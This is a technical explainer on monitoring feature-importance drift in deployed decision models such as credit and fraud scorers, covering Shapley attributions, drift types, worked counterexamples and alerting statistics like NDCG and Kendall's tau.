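# Monitoring feature importance in deployed decision models and deciding when to escalate to a human

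## What a feature-importance monitor watches

Feature-importance monitoring checks a machine-learning model after it has been deployed to make or support decisions about individual cases, such as whether to grant a loan, block a payment or admit a patient. The model computes a score for each case from a list of inputs, or features, such as income or days since the last payment. The monitor tracks how much each feature contributes to the live scores, compares that with its contribution in an earlier period, and raises an alarm when the two diverge. The aim is to detect changes in how the model produces its scores, even when the scores still look normal.

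In October 2019, Claudiu Gruia, a software engineer at Google who worked on models that recommend content to billions of users, received an alert. A feature that Taly and Sato (2021) call F1 in *Monitoring feature attributions* had suddenly lost importance, and the model's accuracy had dropped sharply. A separate team produced F1, and an infrastructure migration had cut its coverage, the share of cases for which it had a value. The model was therefore scoring many cases without an input it relied on. After Gruia retrained the model, two other features, F4 and F6, rose in importance and substituted for F1, and accuracy recovered.

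The fault was in an upstream pipeline that the model's owner did not run, and the importance of one feature led almost directly to it. This is the strongest kind of example in favor of such a monitor, but it is a single success, and it comes from Taly and Sato's post announcing attribution monitoring as a new function of Google's cloud product. The post doesn't include the number of alarms that turned up no fault.

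### Why accuracy alone is not enough

Tracking accuracy is the easiest check when true outcomes arrive quickly, as Taly and Sato acknowledge. A recommender system can record within minutes whether a user clicked, but a lender or payments company has to wait longer for outcomes.

*TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how long fraud reports took to arrive at Ant International, a payments company. Of the reports on transactions from April and May 2026, about 66% arrived within 30 days, 94% within 90, 95% within 95 and 99% within 135. These percentages count only reports received by late October, so the real delays are, if anything, longer.

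Outcomes take longer to arrive in lending. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026) studies borrowers of the Danish lender Nykredit and counts a borrower as defaulting if they meet any of several criteria within 12 months of assessment. One criterion is being more than 90 days overdue on a material debt, an EU rule that Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, sets out in *Default*. A borrower who stops paying the day after assessment therefore takes about three months to meet that criterion, and nobody can mark a borrower as sound until the full year is over. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives wider ranges of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where the final outcome isn't known until the loan matures. Rejected applicants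 never produce a repayment record.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its outcome the blind period. An accuracy figure computed today for a credit model describes decisions made a year ago. If something broke last week, a monitor can check only the inputs, the scores and anything derived from them.

Even when outcomes arrive promptly, overall accuracy can miss a fault in one feature because it averages over all decisions. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, simulated the deployment of a model that predicts how long a hospital procedure will take, training it on one year of records and running it on the next three. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to imitate a common pipeline bug. The model's overall error did not reveal the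 swap, but when they divided the error among the features, the plot for room 6 clearly showed where the swap began. This version of the method needs the true outcomes, so a lender cannot use it during the blind period.

### Attributing one decision to its features

A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one feature raised or lowered one prediction relative to a baseline. In the methods most relevant here, the attributions for a case sum to the difference between its score and the baseline score. Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought several such methods into one framework, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a joint payoff among players.

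Suppose a model has d features. Write v(S) for the score when the features in the set S take their actual values and all the others stay at the baseline. The attribution of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i joins the features already in S. The fraction in front is a probability. If one lines up the features in random order, it is the chance that exactly the members of S come before i, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain. A Shapley value is therefore an average: switch the features from baseline to actual value one at a time, note how far the score moves when i's turn comes, and average over all possible orders.

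Suppose a model has two features, a and b, and computes the score 4a + 2b + 2ab. The score is 0 at the baseline, a = b = 0, and 8 in the case to explain, a = b = 1. The features can change from their baseline values to the case's values in only two orders, a first or b first.

| Order of switching | Change due to a | Change due to b |
|---|---|---|
| a first, then b | 4 − 0 = 4 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| b first, then a | 8 − 2 = 6 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
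| Average | 5 | 3 |

The attributions are 5 and 3, which add up to 8. Feature a gets all of the 4a term, and feature b gets all of the 2b term. The interaction term 2ab contributes 2 points that neither feature could produce alone, and the formula splits them evenly.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, once you choose how to represent a missing feature, only this formula meets three conditions together. The attributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, that feature's attribution must not fall. The last condition matters for comparing importance before and after retraining.

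The attributions also depend on the baseline, which the formula does not specify. If the baseline moves to a = 1, b = 0, where the score is 4, the same case still scores 8 but has attributions of 0 for a and 4 for b. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect with just the product of two features, where one baseline divides the credit equally and another gives it all to the second feature. Both attributions are correct relative to their baselines. SHAP values in the standard definition start from the model's average prediction, so a SHAP value measures how far a feature moved this case's prediction from that average.

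### From one decision to many

Global importance is the average absolute attribution of a feature over many decisions. Without the absolute value, positive and negative attributions would cancel, so a feature that raised half the scores by 3 and lowered the other half by 3 would have an importance of zero. Taly and Sato use this average in Google's monitor, partly because it is in the same units as the score. The software described in AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production* also offers it, along with the median and the mean of squares.

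The two-feature model can show how an incident like F1's changes this number. Suppose the four possible cases are equally common in the reference data, meaning the decisions that define expected behaviour. A pipeline fault then records 0 for half of the values of a that should be 1, and doesn't affect b.

| Case | Attribution of a | Attribution of b | Share of reference data | Share after the fault |
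|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 37.5% |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 4 | 0 | 25% | 12.5% |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 0 | 2 | 25% | 37.5% |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 5 | 3 | 25% | 12.5% |

The global importance of a falls by half, from 2.25 to 1.125. The importance of b also falls, from 1.25 to 1.125, because b now has fewer chances to interact with a. The data for b are unchanged, so a check on b's distribution alone would find nothing. A change in one feature's importance can therefore come from a fault in another feature. Taly and Sato list this sensitivity to interactions as one of the advantages of attributions over raw inputs.

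F4 and F6 at Google rose in importance only after Gruia retrained the model, which changed its function, whereas in the two-feature example the mix of cases changes but the function does not.

### Drift, and drift that does harm

Writers on monitoring use "drift" to mean several things. The definitions here broadly follow *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), which surveys 94 studies.

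- Covariate drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, treat "data drift" as another name for it.
- Concept drift is a change in how the true outcome depends on the inputs, as when the same income and debts come to mean a higher risk of default.
- Prediction drift is a change in the distribution of the model's outputs.
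- A harmful shift is a change that raises the model's error, overall or for a group, beyond what its owner accepts.

F1's loss of coverage was harmful covariate drift, but much covariate drift is harmless. Leest and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which customers will leave an online shop. An alert fires because page visits by younger users have dropped. If a marketing campaign has temporarily drawn in older shoppers, the right response is to wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, the model needs retraining. If someone has changed a data format upstream, the pipeline needs repair. An engineer cannot tell from the alert alone which of these has happened.

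Solozobov classes concept drift as unobservable without outcome labels, because it can occur while the inputs look unchanged.

### The monitor, step by step

Commercial monitors follow much the same sequence. Most of the details below come from Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift*, the documentation for the product that Taly and Sato announced.

1. Log the decisions. The system writes incoming requests to a database table.
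2. Sample them. Computing attributions costs much more than computing a score, so an operator may keep only a fraction, such as half. Google's default is to log everything.
3. Compute attributions for the sampled cases. Done exactly and by brute force, the Shapley formula needs a value for every subset of features, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. For models built from decision trees, which are common on tabular data, Lundberg and colleagues found an exact method whose cost grows far more slowly.
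4. Aggregate per window. A window is the batch of live decisions that the monitor treats as one unit. Google's default is 24 hours and the minimum is one hour.
5. Compare the window with the reference data. The result is the monitor statistic, one number per window (or per feature and window). The simplest is the difference between two averages, though several other distance measures are in use.
6. Test the statistic against a threshold. Google lets the operator set one for each feature.
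7. Escalate. The product can send an email or post to services such as Slack and PagerDuty.

At the fifth step, Google lets users compare live attributions with either of two references. Comparing them with attributions on the training data detects what Google's documentation calls training-serving skew. Comparing them with earlier live attributions detects what it calls "prediction drift". This meaning has little to do with the definition above, so the term can confuse anyone who reads both literatures.

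Feature importance can be monitored without a cloud product. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, a study of emergency-department admissions during COVID-19, describes the core of the method as averaging the SHAP values over a fixed period and checking them periodically. Amazon's cloud product for this kind of monitoring closed to new customers on July 30, 2026. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* illustrates it with an invented college-admissions model, in which the attribution of the SAT score falls from 0.70 in training to 0.10 in live use, while that of class rank rises from 0.05 to 0.70. An admissions office would surely want to know about such a shift, whether or not its decisions had got worse.

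Google Cloud lists the common causes of an alarm: a changed data source, a changed schema or logging practice, a different mix of users (perhaps seasonal), or an update to another model whose output serves as a feature. The seventh step is the least documented. A Slack message can alert someone that a metric has crossed its threshold, but the organisation running the model must decide who has to read the message, how soon, and whether that person may suspend the model.

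### The whole model or a single decision

The alarms described so far concern the model as a whole over a window of decisions, so they naturally go to whoever maintains the model. A monitor can also flag a single decision because its attributions are unusual. A caseworker is the natural person to receive that flag, since they can look at the application or payment before it goes through.

Neither kind of flag can replace the other. In the two-feature example, every case after the fault has a pair of attributions that was already common in the reference data. Someone inspecting cases one by one would find nothing odd, even though the importance of a has halved. Conversely, if a feature that usually contributes nothing moves one score in 10,000 by 40 points, its average contribution rises by only 0.004 points. No sensible threshold would catch that change, but it may have determined the decision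 for the person with that score. Lundberg and colleagues found this pattern in a mortality risk model, where some medical measurements had low global importance but were extremely important for particular people.

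## What a change in feature importance does and does not imply

When a feature-importance monitor raises an alarm, the operator knows that the live attributions differ from the reference attributions, but usually wants to know whether the decisions have got worse. Some of the steps needed to infer this from the change in attributions can be proved, while others have counterexamples with only two inputs.

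*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) works out several of these steps for Shapley values. It holds the model fixed and computes a vector of attributions, one number per feature, for every case in the reference data and in a new batch. An explanation shift, also called an attribution shift, has occurred if the two sets of vectors come from different distributions. Any statistical distance between the distributions can measure its size. This definition covers the whole distribution of the vectors, whereas a typical monitor reduces each feature to one average. It does not use the true outcomes, which limits what anyone can conclude from a shift.

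### Scores and attributions

Attributions add up to the score minus the baseline, so if the distribution of scores differs between two batches, the distribution of attribution vectors must differ too. Mougan and colleagues prove this for two individual cases with different scores, and the extension to whole batches is short.

The argument holds only if the baseline is fixed. Suppose one input of a linear model rises by a constant, which raises every score by 10 points. If the monitor recomputes the average prediction for each window and uses it as the baseline, the baseline also rises by 10 and no attribution changes.

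The guarantee also applies to the vector as a whole, so the change need not appear in any single feature. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025), a doctoral thesis by the 2023 paper's lead author, gives an example about fairness audits that also applies to monitoring. The model computes x1 − x2, where both inputs are coin flips worth 0 or 1. In the reference data the flips are independent, so the score is 0 half the time and 1 or −1 otherwise. If the two inputs always agree in live data, every score is 0. Yet each input still equals 1 half the time, so with a fixed baseline each input's attributions have the same distribution as before. A monitor that checks features one at a time would miss the change. Checking the distribution of the scores as well would catch it and takes almost no extra effort.

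The converse of the guarantee is false, because attributions can change while the distribution of scores stays the same. One example is the model x1 + x2 with independent inputs, where x1 is uniform between 0 and 1 and x2 is uniform between 1 and 2. Swapping the two ranges leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. It is triangular, from 1 to 3 with a peak at 2. (Mougan and colleagues print it as uniform, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) With the reference averages as the baseline, the attributions are x1 − 0.5 and x2 − 1.5, so the swap moves the average attribution of x1 from 0 to 1 and that of x2 from 0 to −1.

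| | Reference data | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | triangular, 1 to 3 | triangular, 1 to 3 |
| Attribution of x1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Attribution of x2 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
| Global importance of each feature | 0.25 | 1 |

The importance of both features quadruples, but the distribution of scores does not change. In Mougan Navarro's version, the true outcome is still x1 + x2 plus noise, so the model is as accurate as before and any alarm would be a false alarm for the model's owner.

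Taly and Sato acknowledge that attribution drifts can cancel in this way, but hold that a large attribution drift usually indicates a large drift in predictions. That seems right as a rule of thumb, since exact cancellation requires a coincidence, but some of these coincidences can easily happen. For example, if a model adds two account balances and the bank moves money from one account type to the other, the result is much like the swap.

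### Inputs and attributions

Most input monitoring checks one feature at a time, and attributions can shift even when every check passes. Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 pairs of normally distributed inputs with no correlation, and 50,000 more with a correlation of 0.2. Each input on its own has the same distribution in both sets. They trained a gradient-boosted tree model on a target equal to x1·x2 plus a little noise, computed SHAP values for both sets, and compared the sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

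| Quantity compared | p-value |
|---|---|
| Values of x1 | 0.33 |
| Values of x2 | 0.60 |
| Attributions of x1 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ |
| Attributions of x2 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸ |

The interaction between the inputs causes this. When both inputs average zero, changing one alone doesn't change the expected product, so the Shapley formula splits the product evenly and each feature gets x1·x2/2. The average of x1·x2 rises from 0 to 0.2 as the correlation rises, so each feature's average attribution rises too.

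The p-values are near 10⁻¹⁵⁰ largely because there are 50,000 samples, but the shift itself is modest. For a model that has learned the product exactly, the share of cases with positive attributions rises from 50% to about 56%, and the average absolute attribution rises by only 2%. A monitor that tracks global importance would probably not raise an alarm, and it would not need to, because the target is still the product of the inputs and the model is still correct.

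The opposite case is an input that drifts while the attributions stay the same. Mougan and colleagues added a third input that had no bearing on the target and shifted it by one standard deviation in the new data. The test detected the shift in that input but no change in the predictions or attributions. The Shapley formula gives zero to a feature that never alters the score, so drift in that feature cannot change the attributions. This is an advantage over input monitoring, because a model may have hundreds of inputs and ignore many of them, and an input monitor would raise alarms about the ignored ones too.

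### A model can fail with no attribution shift

A feature that the model ignores may still matter to the outcome. Taly and Sato give an extreme example using XOR, the function that equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The true outcome is x1 XOR x2, but the model outputs x1 and ignores x2.

| Data | x1 | x2 | Truth | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
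| Live | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Live | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row makes up half of its dataset. In training, x2 was always 0, so x1 predicted the truth perfectly and the model could not learn that x2 mattered. When x2 changes to 1, accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. The model's output still doesn't depend on x2, so x2's attribution stays at zero. Half the values of x1 are still 0 and half are 1, so the distributions of x1's attributions and of the scores don't change either. Monitoring the attributions or the scores would therefore not detect the drop in accuracy.

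An input monitor would detect the jump in x2 at once, which is a good reason to follow Taly and Sato's advice to run both kinds of monitor together. But it can detect the jump only if x2 is among the recorded inputs. A lender might train its model entirely on loans made while interest rates were low, and never record the rate. When rates rise, the same incomes and debts lead to different outcomes, even if the model's inputs stay the same.

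Taly and Sato's false-positive example uses the same model, but the live data contain only cases with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The model gets all of them right, although x1 has drifted from an even mix of 0s and 1s to a constant. Whether an importance monitor raises a false alarm here depends on the attribution baseline. With a baseline of 0, the average absolute attribution of x1 doubles from 0.5 to 1. With the training average of 0.5 as the baseline, the attributions change from a mix of +0.5 and −0.5 to all +0.5, so their average absolute value stays at 0.5.

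The lender's problem is concept drift. Any monitor that computes attributions from the model and its inputs will miss this drift if neither changes, because the attributions will stay the same whatever happens to the outcomes. Mougan Navarro states this and gives an example in which the target changes from αx1 + βx2 to βx1 + αx2 while the input distribution stays the same. The deployed model keeps producing the same attributions while its errors grow.

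A second model trained on the new outcomes would have different attributions. Mougan Navarro tested this by training one model on the target x1²·x2 and another on x1·x2². With 50,000 samples, the distributions of attributions differed detectably, but those of inputs, outcomes and predictions did not. Comparing attributions before and after retraining can therefore reveal concept drift, but retraining requires the new outcomes, and once they arrive, one can measure the error directly.

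*Explanation Shift*, a 2022 workshop paper by Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, presented attribution shift as a better indicator of changes in predictive performance than measures based on inputs or predictions, but its experiments compared distributions and never measured performance. The 2023 paper drops this claim and says that the method can neither detect concept drift nor predict a loss of performance. Attribution shift and harm may still coincide often enough on real data to be useful, but that needs to be tested.

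### Correlation and the linear model

Two sources reach seemingly contradictory conclusions about linear models because they use different kinds of attribution, and each conclusion is correct for its own kind. Taly and Sato say that if a model just adds up its inputs, each feature's attribution drift is proportional to that feature's own drift, so monitoring attributions misses a change in the correlation between features. Mougan and colleagues take a linear model, make two previously independent inputs correlated without changing either one's distribution, and conclude that the attributions change.

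The Shapley formula needs v(S), the score when the model has only the features in S, and someone has to decide what stands in for the rest. There are two common choices:

- **Fixed background.** Fill in the missing features from a fixed set of rows, whatever values the known features take. Sarpong and Commey call this the interventional value.
- **Conditional expectation.** Average over what the missing features would probably be, given the known ones. If income is known and high, the missing credit limit is probably high too.

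Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent. In the model a·x1 + b·x2, suppose x1 and x2 are jointly normal with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ. The expected value of x2 given x1 is then ρ·x1, and the expected value of x1 given x2 is ρ·x2.

| Features known | v(S), conditional | v(S), fixed background |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | a·x1 + bρ·x1 | a·x1 |
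| x2 | b·x2 + aρ·x2 | b·x2 |
| both | a·x1 + b·x2 | a·x1 + b·x2 |

The attribution of x1, written S1, is the average of two steps: from "none" to "x1", and from "x2" to "both". In the conditional column this gives

S1 = a·x1 + (ρ/2)(b·x1 − a·x2)

and in the fixed-background column, where the background rows average zero,

S1 = a·x1

The fixed-background result contains neither ρ nor x2, so a change in correlation cannot affect its distribution. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) reaches the same result for a linear model with three inputs, where the fixed-background values equal each feature's own term and the other values vary with the correlation. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) derives the conditional version and shows that it also reduces to each feature's own term when the features are independent.

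Mougan and colleagues' derivation has some misprints, but the conclusion holds, provided the monitor estimates the conditional expectations from the new data. Their reference inputs are independent, so a monitor that kept the reference expectations would use ρ = 0, get a·x1 again, and find no shift. (If the reference inputs were already correlated, S1 would mix x1 and x2 in fixed proportions, and a change in their correlation would show up to some extent.)

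Deployed monitors mostly compute the version of the attributions that misses a change in correlation between features. According to Sarpong and Commey, KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method for estimating SHAP values, uses a fixed reference by default. The faster algorithm for tree models uses either a reference dataset or averages along the splits that the trees learned in training. Neither option re-estimates how the features are correlated in live data. Taly and Sato's linear example also assumes a fixed background. Google's account is therefore right for a typical deployed monitor. Attributions reflect a change in correlation when the model makes the features interact, as in the product test, but the attributions of individual features don't reflect it when the model only adds the features together.

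Changes that the monitor misses can matter. With a = b = 1, a rise in correlation from 0 to 0.8 increases the standard deviation of the scores from 1.41 to 1.90. Many more cases then land far from the average, where a lender approves or refuses without much thought. This is a milder version of the coin-flip example, and the same simple check on the scores would detect it.

Switching to conditional attributions has a serious drawback, because they don't guarantee that unused features get zero attribution. When b = 0, the model ignores x2, but the conditional attribution of x2 is (ρ/2)·a·x2 because x2 carries information about x1. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) measures importance as the variance of a feature's attributions. In this case, it calculates an importance of ρ²a²/4 for the unused feature and (1 − 3ρ²/4)a² for the one the model uses. The two become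 equal as the correlation approaches 1. The paper treats this as disqualifying and leaves conditional Shapley values out of its numerical comparisons. For a monitor meant to track what the model uses, a fixed background seems the better default, with a separate check for correlations.

### From attribution to reliance

Even a real fall in the importance of income doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies less on income, though people tend to read it that way. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods measure association relative to a chosen reference, so an attribution doesn't show what would happen if somebody's income changed. They also note that an adversary can manipulate attributions while barely altering the predictions. More common problems are correlated features, disagreement between methods and sampling noise.

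#### Correlated features share credit

When two features carry much the same information, an attribution method can divide the credit between them in almost any way. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that SHAP sometimes splits the importance across a highly correlated pair and sometimes gives one feature a positive value and the other a negative one. For example, with a = b = 1 and ρ = 0.8, the conditional formula above assigns attributions of 2.8 and −0.8 to a case with x1 = 2 and x2 = 0, while a fixed background gives 2 and 0.

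The credit-scoring researchers started with the 25 features SHAP ranked highest. They then went through the highly correlated pairs, dropping the lower-ranked feature unless it was in the top 10, until 20 features were left. They kept the top 10 because removing one of them often made the model worse, even when another feature was strongly correlated with it.

Sharing credit between correlated features can also make both look unimportant. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) ran 100 simulations of several models whose true feature importances were known. In a nonlinear model with two equally important correlated features, Shapley values ranked the pair correctly but substantially understated the importance of both. Measures that drop one feature at a time had the same fault because the remaining feature can stand in for the missing one.

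As long as the model and the background stay the same, the split between correlated features is at least a consistent one, and a monitor can compare like with like. Retraining removes that protection. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can have all three of the following properties when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with one another:

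- It is faithful, so it reflects what the particular model does.
- It is stable, so it survives retraining with a different random seed.
- It is complete, so it ranks every pair of features and declares no ties.

When features are collinear, some equally good models rank the same two features in opposite orders. A faithful and complete ranking has to match each model's order, so it can't stay stable when one of these models replaces another.

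When two features are interchangeable, which one ranks higher after retraining is a matter of chance, and the gap between them can be large. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, and the feature that happens to be selected first absorbs most of the shared signal. Caraker and colleagues derive an idealised ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the two importances, where ρ is the correlation between the features, though their experiments led them to add a correction factor. At a correlation of 0.8, the idealised ratio is about 2.8. In random forests, whose trees do not build on one another, the ratio instead approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

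Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, and they think the true share is higher because their survey had little statistical power. They give the example of a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which they say typically have a correlation of 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data. If the model were retrained 20 times, SHAP could rank income as the most important feature in about half of the retrained models and the debt ratio in the other half.

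This complicates tracking importance across model updates, one of the uses that Taly and Sato recommend. When the importance of F4 and F6 rose after the retraining at Google, the loss of F1 was a good explanation because the upstream fault was known. Without such a fault, a similar rise could come from a new random seed. Caraker and colleagues suggest training at least five models to find which pairs of features are unstable. They also suggest averaging the SHAP values of 25 or more models, which brought the rate of reversals below 1% in their tests. The drawbacks are that interchangeable features come out as ties and that the average describes a family of models rather than the one making the decisions.

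An easier precaution is to add up the attributions of related features and monitor the total, which Taly and Sato suggest for groups such as the features that describe a house's location. In the two-feature linear model, the conditional attributions sum to a·x1 + b·x2 whatever the correlation, so the total does not depend on how the formula splits the credit. But a total hides changes inside the group. If x1 and x2 in the swapped-ranges example were grouped, the distribution of their total would not change.

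#### Methods disagree

LIME, the best-known alternative to SHAP, perturbs a case at random many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared the two methods' global rankings for a credit-risk model. The two rankings shared 8 of their top 10 features but ordered them differently. The rank correlation was 0.43, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero with only eight features. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns their home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The models inside the ensemble agreed with one another much better than the two attribution methods did.

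This also happens outside credit. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier study of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that the methods disagree mostly because they define a missing feature, a baseline or a neighbourhood differently, so the disagreement is weak evidence about the model. This is fairly reassuring for monitoring, which compares results from the same method. But the method and all its settings have to be the same on both sides of the comparison. A software update that changes the default baseline could shift the attributions even if neither the model nor the data had changed.

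The methods also differ in how much their attributions vary from run to run. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined how the attribution of age changes when the model receives age in bands instead of as a number. SHAP's attributions moved 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's, although according to the paper, part of this gap may come from how the two methods define an attribution. When the researchers repeated the calculation with nothing changed, LIME's attributions varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. LIME's rankings agreed less between two such repeats than between the two versions of age, although this comparison is slightly unfair because the two versions shared a random seed and the repeats did not. If a method is that noisy, the monitor needs either many cases or a wide threshold.

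#### Sampling noise

SHAP values vary between runs when the software estimates them by sampling. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and input the same and reran the calculation five times with different background rows. They used 100 rows each time, which is common in SHAP's own tutorials. For a neural network called FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset about borrowers, two runs on the same case gave different top features 42.9% of the time. A better way of choosing the background rows lowered this to 32.0%. The usual top feature kept its place in about 70% of runs on Give Me Some Credit, compared with 96–97% on two much smaller datasets.

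The attributions themselves changed little between runs, and by a standard measure of distance between attribution vectors, hardly any pair of runs differed by more than the researchers' reference level. The rankings still changed because many features had nearly equal attributions. A monitor that tracks the size of each attribution should therefore be more stable than one that tracks ranks or "the top three reasons". High confidence in a prediction did not ensure a stable explanation. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several models' explanations were less stable for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

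One obvious remedy is to compress the background into a few representative points. This made the runs agree much better, but it also changed the quantity they were estimating. On Give Me Some Credit, the results were roughly 3 to 8 times as far from those obtained with the full training data as the results from randomly chosen rows were. Another remedy is more sampling, but it is slow. A single run over 9,000 cases, with 100 background rows, took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. For tree models, the exact algorithm avoids most of these problems, which is a good practical reason to use it where it applies.

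Averaging over a window reduces errors that are independent from case to case, but not an error that all the cases share, such as the one that comes from explaining them with the same 100 background rows. If the monitor draws new rows for each window, the baseline moves slightly, and importance moves with it. Using the same rows for the reference data and every later window removes this source of false alarms. The sampling budget also has to stay the same. When a feature's true attribution is near zero, its estimates scatted on both sides of zero, so the average of their absolute values is too high. Cutting the budget widens the scatter, which makes the weakest features appear to gain importance.

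## Measuring how far importance has moved

The monitor computes attributions with the same settings for a window and for the reference data, producing two tables with one row per decision and one column per feature. The monitor statistic reduces the difference between the tables to a single number that can be compared with a threshold. Every such statistic misses some changes, and which changes are missed varies considerably among the popular statistics.

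### The difference in average absolute attribution

Google's statistic is the simplest. For feature j, with n decisions in the window and m in the reference data, it is

Δⱼ = | (1/n) Σ |φⱼ(x)| − (1/m) Σ |φⱼ(x)| |

where the first sum runs over the window and the second over the reference data. In the earlier example of a pipeline fault in feature a, Δ is 1.125 for a and 0.125 for b, so the statistic points to the faulty input.

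Taly and Sato name two alternatives, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but prefer the plain difference, which is in the score's own units. The meaning of a difference therefore depends on those units. If the score is a probability, a difference of 0.3 means 30 percentage points. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in many tree models, a contribution of 0.3 multiplies the odds by about 1.35.

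An average can stay the same while the attributions behind it change completely. If a feature used to move every score by 1 point and now moves one score in ten by 10 points and the rest not at all, Δ is zero. Δ is also zero if a feature that used to raise half the scores by 3 points and lower the other half by 3 now raises all of them by 3.

The estimate of Δ also depends on how precisely the software computes each attribution. The example code in Google Cloud's *Run monitoring jobs* samples two feature orders per case, which takes little compute but makes the attributions noisy, so the reference data need the same setting.

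### Rankings

Amazon's monitor compares rankings instead. Its statistic is the normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that search engines use to grade a list of results. Sort the features by their importance in the live data, and let a(f′ᵢ) be the *reference* importance of the feature now in position i. Then

NDCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ)/log₂(i + 1) ÷ Σ a(fᵢ)/log₂(i + 1)

where fᵢ is the feature in position i of the reference ranking. The divisors log₂(i + 1) are 1, 1.58 and 2 for the first three positions, so importance counts for less further down the list. NDCG is 1 when the order has not changed, and Amazon's monitor raises an alert below 0.90.

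In AWS's hypothetical admissions model, the reference importances are 0.70 for SAT score, 0.50 for grade point average (GPA) and 0.05 for class rank. The denominator of NDCG is therefore 0.70 + 0.50/1.58 + 0.05/2 = 1.040. The order is reversed in the live data, so the numerator is 0.05 + 0.50/1.58 + 0.70/2 = 0.715, and NDCG is 0.715/1.040 = 0.69. Other changes to the model give the following results.

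| Live ranking | NDCG | Alert below 0.90? | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class rank, GPA, SAT (full reversal) | 0.69 | yes | −1 |
| GPA, SAT, class rank (top two swapped) | 0.93 | no | 0.33 |
| SAT, class rank, GPA (class rank moves up to second) | 0.94 | no | 0.33 |
| SAT, GPA, class rank, with SAT down from 0.70 to 0.51 | 1.00 | no | 1 |

In the third row, a feature that hardly mattered has overtaken GPA and the monitor raises no alert, which should worry an admissions office. In the last row, the SAT score has lost more than a quarter of its importance, but NDCG has not changed.

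In *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021) explain that they chose NDCG because it responds to changes in the order of features, and responds more when a feature that falls had a high attribution in training. However, NDCG uses only the order of the live attributions, so live values of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 would give the same score of 0.69 as AWS's values of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70.

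NDCG can also miss the kind of fault that an importance monitor is best at finding. For example, a model might have ten features with reference importances of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. If a pipeline fault wipes out the top feature, it drops to last place and the other nine move up one. Δ for that feature is 10, but NDCG is 0.94, which is too high to trigger an alert, because the other nine features keep their order and contribute most of the numerator.

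NDCG can also jump when two features are nearly tied in the live data. The fault in feature a left both a and b with an importance of 1.125, so sampling noise determines which ranks first. NDCG is 1.00 if a ranks first and 0.88 if b does, so the same fault would trigger an alert on some days and not on others.

Kendall's tau, in the last column of the table, counts pairs of features. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs have switched, then

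τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

so a tau of 0.82 means that 9% of pairs have switched. Every pair counts equally, which means that two negligible features trading places at the bottom of the list lower tau as much as the top two doing so. NDCG is much better in this respect, because swapping two features that were nearly equal in the reference data costs almost nothing.

Top-k overlap is the share of the k most important features that are still among the top k. It doesn't reflect changes in order within the top k or changes among the features below it. Some researchers instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either top-k list. If one of the top ten features is replaced, the overlap is 0.90 and the Jaccard index is 9/11, or about 0.82.

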